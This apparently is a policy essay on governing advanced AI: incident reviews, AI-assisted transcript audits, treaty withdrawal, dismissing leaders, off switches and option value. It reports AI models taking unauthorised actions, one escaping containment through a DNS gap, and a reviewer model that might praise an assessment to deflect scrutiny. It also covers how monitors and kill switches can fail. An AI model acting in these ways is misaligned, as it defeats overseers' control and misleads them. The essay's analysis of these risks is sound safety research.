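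An incident can prompt a fairly quick review. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs of a security test, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out 80 days later, alongside an independent report. Cotra notes that by then Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

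An incident can prompt a review only once someone notices it, and the January break-in went unnoticed until August. Anthropic's August report also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers the company uses against chemical and biological misuse. Classifiers are programs that screen what a model reads and writes, and one can be missing without anything going visibly wrong. A scheduled inspection that counted them might have found the gap much sooner.

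A review after an accident can also blame too narrow a cause. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic told Congress that the earlier break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected the test to the internet, and later walked this back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites poor operational security but also two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Engineers who accepted the first explanation would have fixed the connection without correcting the models.

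Triggers based on ability have a different weakness, because somebody with an interest in the answer usually does the measuring. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Suppose the trigger is a speed-up of 2, and the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. There is then a 44 per cent chance that the true figure is 2 or more, but a company that reads the rule literally would do nothing. A well-drafted rule would require a review once the chance that the true figure had reached the trigger passed, say, 20 per cent, and would leave the estimate to the outside evaluator.

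Reviews are usually timed to a model's release, which is becoming less useful as companies make more use of models they haven't released. METR finds it more promising to assess a whole company periodically than one model at its launch. Even then, the findings go out of date quickly. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the report's cut-off date, a month before publication, already looked old. METR's review of the section on automated research came out 113 days after the date it covered.

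The twelve-state agency's panel could inspect everything once a year, so that a review happens even if nothing prompts one. It could also start a review within days of a serious incident, a worrying test result or a request from any three member states. Three states should be enough to start a review, even if they would be too few to end a safeguard, because an unnecessary review wastes some time without removing any protection.

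### When AI writes and judges the reviews

After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At five minutes each, a person would have needed about 380 working years, so without an AI reviewer hardly any would have been reviewed. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

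Finding all four incidents is mildly reassuring, but a reviewer that catches 70 per cent of serious incidents would still have a 24 per cent chance of doing so (0.7⁴). The engineers could learn more by planting several hundred fake incidents of many kinds, without telling whoever runs the review, and counting how many the reviewer catches.

Reviewers could estimate how many incidents they missed with the method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they failed to count. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 incidents in a set of transcripts, a second finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60 per cent. If it found the same share of all incidents, the total is about 30 / 0.6, or 50. The two found 46 between them, so they missed about four.

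The estimate depends on the two reviewers making independent mistakes. Two copies of one model would tend to find and miss the same incidents, so their lists would nearly match and the estimate of missing incidents would be close to zero. Models from different companies may be less independent than they look. Kolt and colleagues point out that a weakness to one kind of attack can spread across models with similar designs. They also warn that using AI models to evaluate other models could create feedback loops in which problems quickly reinforce themselves.

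AI has begun to judge the arguments as well as the transcripts. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment. Praise from Claude is weak evidence that the assessment is sound, because a misaligned model might also write a favourable review to discourage further investigation. Its criticisms are more useful, because people can check whether a particular fault is there, whatever the model's motives.

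As AI systems take over more of this work, reviewers' independence will depend less on whether they have friends at the company and more on whose models they use. Reviewers who run the company's model on the company's computers, and read summaries that model has written, would not be independent even if a regulator paid their salaries. They would need models from more than one developer, machines the company doesn't control, and raw records that no AI had edited. They would also need planted errors that only they knew about, and enough human experts to check a random sample by hand. The sample can be small. If a reviewing model has wrongly cleared 1 per cent of the transcripts in a batch, people who read 300 of them at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that it wrongly cleared.

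## Leaving a settlement, removing its rulers and stopping its systems

Suppose the agency's review panel finds that the virus rule is causing deaths, and the staff still won't change it. A member state could leave the agency, the members could dismiss its head, or an engineer could switch off the model. These are separate powers, though people tend to assume that a settlement that allows one allows them all. If one state leaves, the agency still applies the rule in the other eleven. A new head may keep the model running unchanged. If an engineer switches the model off, the old head can order it switched back on.

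### Exit and voice

*Exit* means the right and practical ability of a member, state or user to leave an arrangement. The economist Albert Hirschman made the term famous in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines how people respond when an organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave, or they can use what he called *voice*, which includes complaining, voting and organising to change it from within. Economists had mostly favoured exit, because a firm that loses customers has a reason to improve.

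Hirschman had seen Nigeria's state railway stay bad even though lorries competed with it for freight. He concluded that the lorries were part of the reason. The customers who suffered most from late deliveries, and would have complained the most, were the first to switch. Their departure hardly hurt the railway, because the government covered its losses, and its managers no longer had to deal with their complaints.

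Something similar could happen at the agency. Suppose seven of the twelve states want to narrow the virus rule, which is enough for a majority. If the two of those seven with the biggest vaccine industries lose patience and leave before the vote, only five of the remaining ten states want the change, and the vote is tied. Researchers in the two departing states may be better off, but the rule lasts longer everywhere else.

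AI companies lose critics this way too. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly over how to develop AI safely. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, criticised the company's safety culture and joined Anthropic. These departures gave OpenAI a more safety-minded competitor but left fewer people inside OpenAI who were likely to object.

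Exit can also strengthen voice, since managers pay more attention to people who might leave. For decades East Germany got rid of many dissidents by allowing or forcing them to go west, which kept the opposition weak. But in 1989 so many people escaped through Hungary that those who stayed began protesting in the streets, and the regime collapsed within months. Hirschman wrote in 1993 that leaving and protesting had reinforced each other.

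The effect of leaving depends largely on who bears the loss. A company that sells AI by subscription loses revenue whenever a customer leaves, whereas a treaty body with guaranteed funding may be glad to see its critics go.

### How North Korea left the nuclear treaty

MIRI's draft treaty would halt work on superintelligence under a council of the United States and China. Article XV lets a state withdraw, with a notice period and grounds much like those in older treaties, but it requires far more of a state that leaves than they do.

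| Treaty | Notice | Grounds | What a departing state must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | Extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests | Explain those events to the other members and the UN Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days | The same | Explain those events, and keep to other international law on chemical weapons |
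| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | One year | None needed | Nothing more |
| MIRI's draft (2025) | Twelve months | Extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests | Give up or disable its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment |

Each state decides for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger, so requiring those grounds doesn't prevent any state from leaving. But a departing state must give its reasons, and the notice period gives the others time to persuade it to stay or to prepare for its departure.

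North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In March 1993, after international inspectors asked to see two sites where they suspected it was hiding nuclear waste, it gave notice that it would leave. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again and claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice, because it had already served the rest in 1993. The other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

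The inspectors' agency referred the matter to the Security Council that February. The Council discussed it in April but took no action. By then North Korea had expelled the inspectors, and during 2003 it extracted plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods that the inspectors had kept under seal since the 1990s. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later. Scher and colleagues cite the case as evidence that such penalties may not be enough.

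The notice period did little good because nobody used it. North Korea also left with material and equipment it had built up as a member, and was punished only after it had the bomb.

### Leaving under Article XV

Article XV of the MIRI draft seems designed to prevent all of this. During the twelve-month notice period, the departing state must cooperate with the treaty's officials until they can certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must move its AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the Council approves, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence, any remaining member may still take what the draft calls protective actions against it, from cyberattacks to air strikes. The Council reviews each action afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond anything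 they readily found in earlier treaties.

They have a serious reason for being so strict. After North Korea left the nuclear treaty, other countries could still deter it from using its bombs. But *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that nobody may be allowed to build superintelligence even once. If that is right, letting states leave freely would allow any capable state to impose an irreversible risk on everyone else. Suppose twelve states could build it, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of leaving to do so. The chance that at least one leaves within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 per cent.

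The ability to leave is a check on the treaty body, and Article XV removes most of it. A state that thought the Council was abusing its powers would have to give up the chips that ran its hospitals' and businesses' existing AI. It would also lose its right as a member to complain about protective actions, while remaining exposed to them. The Council would know that hardly any government could bear these losses, so it could ignore threats to leave and many of the complaints that such threats would normally back up.

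The article would probably restrain weak states much more than strong ones, which are the most able to build superintelligence. If Belgium gave notice, the Council could send people to collect its chips, but nobody could collect the United States' chips without its consent. In February 2019 the United States announced that it would leave its treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles, citing Russian violations. The treaty ended six months later, even though it had been agreed for an unlimited time.

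Scher and colleagues mention harsher methods that might keep a superpower in a settlement. China and the United States could install switches in each other's AI clusters that would shut the clusters down permanently. New chips could carry locks that disable them unless several countries keep renewing their approval, or the most important data centres could move to third countries that could seize or destroy them. All of these would make a sudden departure harder. But whoever held the switches could also use them against a country that had merely complained, and a permanent shutdown ordered because of a false alarm would be a mistake that nobody could undo. Chip locks look better here, since the other countries could renew their approval once the alarm turned out to be false.

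It would help to treat leaving the limits on AI separately from leaving the Council that runs them. Members need some way to hold a bad Council to account, but nobody needs a right to build something that might kill everyone. A member state's notice of withdrawal could start an independent inquiry into its complaint, with the limits still in force. If a third of the members gave notice in the same year, the Council's powers could lapse unless a majority of all members renewed them. If they lapsed, caretakers would keep the limits in place until the members agreed on a new Council.

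The treaty should also favor storing a departing state's chips over destroying them, so that the state could have them back if it returned or if the limits proved unnecessary. The chips would have to be stored somewhere the state couldn't reach, unlike North Korea's fuel rods, which were under seal but still in North Korea.

### Can amendment replace exit?

People may not mind much that they can't leave an arrangement if they can change it. Under Article XIV of the MIRI draft, the Council can amend the treaty by consensus among its members. Any other country may send it a recommendation, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. All members can attend a review conference every three years, but the article gives the conference no power to change anything.

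The commentary describes major revisions as needing substantial support from the parties, but the article itself requires only the Council's agreement, so at first China and the United States could change the terms for everyone else. Under the nuclear treaty, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. A country that joined MIRI's treaty might find itself bound by rules it had never accepted and unable in practice to leave, so the power to amend the treaty would not make up for the lack of a workable exit.

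The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft has the opposite fault. Any member may propose an amendment, and a third must support considering it, but a single vote against defeats it. If each of 100 members independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a sensible change, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Amending the nuclear treaty takes only a majority that includes the main nuclear powers, yet its members have never done so.

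Both drafts make amendment hard so that governments can't weaken the limits under short-term pressure. This is a poor reason to make the people who run the limits hard to remove as well. A treaty could require near-unanimity to raise the ceiling on training but let two-thirds of the members change who sits on the Council. The version on the book's website already does part of this. The members elect ten of its Council's fifteen seats for two-year terms, and two-thirds of the Council can recall the official who runs the agency. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other five seats and can't be voted out.

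### Whom can voters dismiss?

On 3 November 2026 American voters gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. The vote did not change who runs any AI company. The new majority can pass laws that bind the companies, but President Trump can veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. In September Trump told journalists that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes", even though the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). People in other countries use the same companies' models but could not vote in the election.

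Elections would also be slow to change an international agency. Suppose the twelve member countries each vote every four years, with one election every four months. If all twelve governments support the virus rule, voters would need at least two years to replace seven of them, even if they voted out every government at the first opportunity.

A company's board can in principle dismiss its chief executive, but it may lack the power to make the decision last, whether or not the decision is right. OpenAI's board belonged to a nonprofit and did not answer to shareholders. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors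 who had dismissed him left the board.

The employees had that power because they could leave and the company could not work without them. Another time they might use it to correct a mistake, by forcing out a reckless chief executive. But the threat to resign weakens as AI does more of their work, and if a company's models did nearly all its research, resignations would do it little harm.

A board committee still oversees safety decisions at OpenAI. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. OpenAI also promises in the framework to halt development of a model that reaches a critical level of risk until it has specified good enough safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026)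 points out that the framework is voluntary, although EU law now requires the leading AI companies to have some such policy. A director who thought the leaders had broken the promise would have to persuade the rest of the board to overrule or dismiss them, and would surely remember that when the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he was reinstated within days.

Shareholders normally elect the board, but some technology founders hold special shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders can't remove him or anyone he wants to keep. They can leave by selling their shares, but the buyers will be people who object less.

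Courts can award damages and forbid particular conduct, but American courts seldom second-guess directors who acted honestly and took reasonable care. Litigation is also slow. The United States government sued Microsoft in May 1998 for abusing its monopoly, and in June 2000 a judge ordered the company to split in two. An appeals court overturned the order a year later, three years after the suit began.

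Regulators mostly have power over products, not the people who make them. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in Europe, but not to replace the people who built it. US bank regulators, by contrast, can remove an executive whose misconduct endangers a bank and ban him from the industry. Congress could create a similar power over the heads of the largest AI projects and require a court to confirm each removal, to keep a president from using the power against companies he dislikes.

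### OpenAI's September pause

Off switches can fail, even though they make a system look much easier to stop than its owner is to dismiss. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model that should have had no internet access found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It used the gap to consult an outside chatbot about a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

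OpenAI had tightened its rules the month before. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff were to pause a run immediately if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm. Under that rule, the September run should have stopped after about 45 minutes, but it continued for nearly three hours.

On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any work in which those models used tools. It told Condon that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, and said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Three days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any run of this type. That would make stopping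 the default, though OpenAI sets its own guidelines and can rewrite them.

Customers would hardly have noticed the pause in training, since they still had the existing models. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and the service through which other businesses use OpenAI's models kept running normally. OpenAI lost some time and the training run itself, which it decided not to restart.

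The August measures were more burdensome. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many jobs stayed stopped until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that the new monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by about a fifth, while Anthropic said it had no need to slow down. But the burden fell on OpenAI, which could decide whether to accept it.

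OpenAI has since described a quicker switch for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the switch halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), monitoring software, which can suspend serious cases itself, sends the switch the number of a job that has to stop. The next time that job requests more output, the computers running the model check whether it still has permission, and refuse if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because those computers keep a temporary record of permissions instead of looking them up each time. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

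The switch should fix the fault that let the September run continue after the alert. It doesn't make staff decide faster, and if they take the full 30 minutes to consider an alert, the last 35 seconds are 2 per cent of the total. The switch also can't undo what a model has already done on somebody else's computers, or reach copies outside the company, such as published weights. OpenAI controls the switch, and a bill called the Kill Switch Act was still before Congress when Forkast covered the August pause.

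The system *fails closed*, meaning that if it breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the computers refuse every request until it is working again. This is a sensible default for research, where an unnecessary stop wastes a few hours' work, but it would be a terrible one for a model that hospitals used to treat patients, because anyone who could damage the control system could stop the treatment. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking its public services offline.

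### When nobody can afford to stop

Suppose a group of hospitals has 1,000 scans to read each day (the figures here are invented). Twenty radiologists used to read 50 each. The hospitals then bought an AI system that reads scans well and stopped replacing radiologists who retired, so only four are left. Somebody now discovers that the system misreads 1 per cent of scans, or ten a day.

If the managers switch off the faulty system, the four radiologists can read 200 scans a day and 800 go unread. If 5 per cent of scans show something urgent, 40 urgent cases a day go unnoticed. Keeping the system on is then the better choice, even though everyone knows about the fault and anyone could turn the system off in seconds. With the original twenty radiologists, the managers could have stopped it at once and lost only money.

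The managers don't need all twenty radiologists back. With ten of them and a contract for another company's system to read 400 scans a day, only 100 scans a day would go unread, five of them urgent. Stopping the faulty system would then do less harm than keeping it.

Fallback staff also have to stay good at the work. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during bowel examinations. When these doctors worked without AI, they found at least one growth in 22 per cent of patients, down from 28 per cent before they started using it. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop, but the result is a good reason for hospitals to have doctors do some of the work unaided every week.

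A rival supplier can take over the work of a stopped system only if it has spare capacity. Suppose four companies share the market equally and run their computers at 80 per cent of capacity. If one has to stop, the other three can take on three-quarters of its work. If they run at 90 per cent, they can take on only a third. Companies don't like paying for idle machines, so a regulator that wants the option of stopping any one of them may have to require some spare capacity. The rival's model must also be free of the fault that caused the shutdown, which is less likely if both companies trained their models in similar ways.

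Undoing the mistake may not restore the service, either. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

The only way to be sure that a substitute works is to try it. In about 2010 engineers at Netflix began running a program that shut down their own servers at random during working hours, when staff were there to respond. They found the parts of the service that couldn't cope and repaired them before a real breakdown. The twelve-state agency could do something similar by withdrawing its model from one group of hospitals for a day, first with notice and later without. It should start with scans that can wait, and let doctors call the model back if a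 patient is in danger. If the hospitals can't get through a planned day without the model, managers will find out while they still have time to hire radiologists.

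## What to make hard to change, and what openness costs

The hospitals in the last example need to employ ten radiologists, though four could do the everyday work, so that they can stop using the AI system if it misreads scans. If the system never fails, they will have paid six radiologists they didn't need. Most ways of keeping a decision open have a similar drawback, such as idle staff, a year's delay or the risk that a later vote goes wrong. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to tell when keeping a decision open is worth the drawbacks, mostly by thinking about land and forests.

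### The value of waiting to learn

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) examines when to develop wild land, given that nobody can restore it afterwards. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) studies a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the road is worth 100. The forest is worth 160 if it contains rare species and 20 if it doesn't, and the chances are equal, so on average it is worth 90. A planner who compares the averages builds the road. But a planner who first spends a year surveying the forest can keep it if it turns out to be worth 160, and build if it turns out to be worth 20:

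0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 100 = 130

The extra 30 is the *option value*, the value added by being able to revise a choice after learning more. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula, which for the road is:

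Option value = E[max(forest, road)] − max(E[forest], E[road])

E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. In the first term the planner chooses after learning the facts, and in the second the planner chooses before learning them. The difference can't be negative, because the planner can always ignore what they learn. It is zero if the planner would learn nothing from the survey or could not act on the results.

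A positive option value doesn't always justify waiting. If a year's delay cut the value of the road from 100 to less than 40, the planner should build at once. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the 1974 paper never denied this. It argued that planners should count the loss of flexibility as a cost and weigh it against the benefits in the usual way.

The cost of committing before learning more can be large or small. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes some of the few attempts to measure it. In a study of Costa Rican forests, option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary considerations, such as the forests' value to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing early came to over three-quarters of what they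 would pay.

### A choice between two plans

Suppose the twelve states behind the imaginary AI agency have to choose between plan A, a single shared laboratory, and plan B, national laboratories under common limits. Plan A has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, plan A is worth 100 and plan B is worth nothing. If it is wrong, plan B is worth 100 and plan A is worth nothing. If the states commit to plan A permanently, the expected value is 60.

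They could also start with plan A and review it later. The review catches half of wrong choices, but it leads them to abandon a right choice 10 per cent of the time, and each switch costs 10.

| Plan A is | After the review, the states | Chance | Value | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Keep A | 0.54 | 100 | 54 |
| Right | Switch to B | 0.06 | −10 | −0.6 |
| Wrong | Switch to B | 0.20 | 90 | 18 |
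| Wrong | Keep A | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 71.4 |

The review misses half of all mistakes but is still worth 11.4, because catching the other half adds 18 and false alarms subtract 6.6. A perfect review would be worth 36. If the states were more than about 80 per cent sure of plan A to begin with, they would do better to ignore this review, because it would be too unreliable to justify changing their minds.

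Keeping the choice open may also give somebody a chance to seize power. Moving staff and chips from one laboratory to twelve might require an official with emergency powers, for example, and the official might keep them. If a seizure reduces the value of everything to zero, openness stops being worth it when:

71.4 × (1 − chance of seizure) = 60

The chance of seizure is then about 16 per cent. Spread over ten years, that is about 1.7 per cent a year, and over fifty years about 0.35 per cent a year. So if the risk continues for as long as the choice stays open, the states should hold the review as soon as they can expect to learn something from it.

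This threshold depends heavily on how bad a seizure would be. The calculation gives permanent tyranny a value of zero, the same as picking the wrong plan. If tyranny is instead as bad as the right plan is good, with a value of −100, the threshold falls to less than 7 per cent. But fixing plan A for ever doesn't rule out a seizure, and a laboratory that nobody can close might be more tempting to seize. If the fixed plan carries a 10 per cent risk of its own, the states could accept a risk of up to 24 per cent with the open one, again counting a seizure as zero. People who disagree about whether to keep a settlement open may do so because they disagree about how much openness adds to the risk of a seizure.

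### How fast to adopt a technology that might be dangerous

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to AI. In their model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. If it does come, some of the industries that have switched can't go back, and the more powerful the technology has become, the more damage it does. In outline, an industry should switch when:

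Extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to go back × loss from being stuck

The paper illustrates this with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology when it arrives cannot stop using it. The damage is between one and five times an industry's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. By the paper's formula, no more than about 5 per cent of industries should have switched to the technology after 20 years. All of them should have switched after about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and after almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

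The paper's most surprising result is that a technology that grows faster should spread more slowly. Faster growth would mean more damage in a disaster. The technology's benefits also grow almost as fast as people discount the future, so a short delay loses little of their value. The result holds only if the damage would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to switch sooner.

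Private companies would switch to the new technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing it, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until it has proved fairly safe.

Treating 40 years as a recommendation would be a mistake. The paper says the values of its main parameters are hugely uncertain. It also measures welfare by the output enjoyed by one representative household that never dies. That household loses little if a drug arrives 40 years late, but most of the patients who needed it would have died by then.

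In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) argues that many harms become visible only when people use the technology. He disputes another assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, that people learn about the danger just by waiting, however few industries use the technology.

Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, where AI might be hard to remove even after it was clear that pupils were learning less. Suppose that AI tutors bring benefits worth 10 a year, but there is a 40 per cent chance that they also do damage worth 30 a year, and the only way to find out is to use them. On average, the first year is worth 10 − 0.4 × 30, or −2. If schools can drop the tutors once the damage shows, they will use them in the second year only if they are harmless, which adds 0.6 × 10, or 6, for a total of 4. If schools can't drop the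 tutors, the second year is also worth −2, and the total is −4. Being able to reverse a decision therefore makes it reasonable to try things sooner.

Economists had much the same argument about land in the 1980s. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that an oil company may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is oil. But they thought most environmental questions were different, since biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without clearing it. They also asked how much development people need in order to learn, since an oil company can drill a few exploratory wells without developing the whole coast.

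Whether to look for an AI system's harms before release or learn about them through use probably depends on the harm. Testers can find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons before anyone releases it, so it would be foolish to release it to find out. Nobody can learn in a laboratory what ten years of AI tutoring does to children, but a few hundred schools could try it before the rest do, though they would have to keep enough ordinary teaching to be able to stop.

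### Mistakes that nobody survives

Trial and error works only if people survive the errors. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He pointed out that people learned to deal with epidemics, earthquakes and wars by living through many of them. An existential disaster would leave nobody to learn from it, so people would have to foresee it, act beforehand and accept the sacrifices involved.

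Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI apply this to superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they argue that testing doesn't solve the problem, because an AI that people can safely test has no realistic chance of killing everyone and can tell that it doesn't. Engineers therefore have to infer how an AI that does have that chance will behave from how weaker systems behave without it.

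Building in a means of correction may not help either. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) recalls the Viking 1 Mars lander, which engineers had designed to receive new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to manage its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna at Earth, so the lander could no longer receive instructions, and NASA never regained contact.

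In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Carlsmith accepts that there may be a moment when an AI could take over the world if it tried, and that people would then depend entirely on its motives. But before then, people can learn from failures they survive, for example by catching a weaker system trying to take over. Engineers got the Moon landing right the first time by practising in less dangerous conditions. Carlsmith also thinks people should try to prevent that moment from arriving by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI. This would be harder against many AI systems acting together, because people may need some of those systems to guard against the others.

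The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has likewise argued that experiments will teach people a lot before the critical moment. Those lessons may still not be enough. Some people discussing *Irretrievability* online concluded that the two sides disagree mainly about how well lessons from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones. Lawfare's review of the book calls its central thesis unproven, partly because Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle, and perhaps can't settle, what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

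If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, any plan to build superintelligence first and correct it afterwards would fail. The error-correction test doesn't support such a plan either. A machine that nobody can stop would leave no one able to correct mistakes, so a settlement fails the test if it lets a company build one without knowing how it will behave. Bostrom rules out this step for the same reason.

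The objection does mean that mistakes have to be corrected earlier. Popper liked to say that people can let their theories die in their place, and here critics would have to do that by finding the flaw while the machine was still a design. The six questions therefore apply to the company's safety case, including who would notice that its argument was wrong and who could stop construction. The test doesn't establish how much confidence those people need. If they ever approve a machine that could overpower them, they will be relying on theory and on their experience with weaker systems, and a review clause won't help if they are wrong.

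### What delay costs

Waiting can also do permanent harm, even though all this seems to favour it. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate change. A government that postpones cutting emissions avoids spending money it can't get back, but it allows warming it can't undo.

With AI, the permanent harm of delay includes the deaths of people whom better technology would have cured. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one death in twenty, a ten-year delay would lead to 30 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If safety research during those ten years would lower it from 10 to 2 per cent, the delay saves far more lives than it loses. But someone who thinks the risk was only 0.1 per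 cent to begin with should oppose the delay, because it would lose more lives than it could save.

Other disasters could also happen in the meantime, including some that advanced AI might have prevented, such as an engineered plague. Take the same fall in risk, from 10 to 2 per cent, and suppose that each year of waiting carries some chance of a different catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The ten-year delay improves humanity's chance of survival only if:

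(1 − yearly risk)¹⁰ × 0.98 > 0.90

This holds as long as the yearly risk is below about 0.85 per cent, though nobody knows the real figures. If researchers learn nothing during the ten-year delay, the chance of extinction from AI will still be 10 per cent at the end, and people will have run the other risks for no benefit.

Delay can also close off choices. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* warns that someone who waits may miss the time when acting would have worked. For example, a treaty on AI chips gets harder to enforce once thousands of unregistered clusters exist. A delay that never ended would itself be an existential disaster by Bostrom's definition, which includes a "crunch", where people survive but can never develop beyond their present condition.

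### Rules that no majority may change

Viking's engineers could have stored the antenna software where a battery update could not change it. Lawyers do something similar through *entrenchment*, which means making a rule harder to change, or a holder of power harder to replace, than ordinary rules and officials are.

Popper's rule that no majority may abolish the means of removing a government is the strictest form of entrenchment. In his 1988 essay, Popper noted that most constitutions would let a two-thirds or three-quarters majority vote against democracy, and so provide for its abolition.

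That had happened in Germany on 23 March 1933, when the Reichstag voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it, including laws that departed from the constitution. The vote was well over the two-thirds the constitution required, but the government had arrested many opposition members or driven them into hiding, and armed stormtroopers stood in the chamber.

West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, therefore prevents any majority from changing some principles. Most of it can be amended by a two-thirds vote in each house of parliament, and this has happened more than 60 times. But Article 79(3), which Germans call the eternity clause, forbids any amendment that affects human dignity, democracy, the separation of powers, the division of the country into states or the states' role in making laws.

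Someone still has to interpret an unchangeable rule. In 1968 parliament amended the Basic Law so that the authorities could tap some people's telephones without ever telling them, and so that a body appointed by parliament, rather than the courts, would check the taps. In 1970 the Constitutional Court ruled by five votes to three that this didn't violate the eternity clause. People who don't know that the state is listening can't complain about it, so the case was about whether a mistake could be found. The clause also doesn't list itself among the things it protects. Most German lawyers think parliament couldn't get round it by repealing it first, but the clause should have said so.

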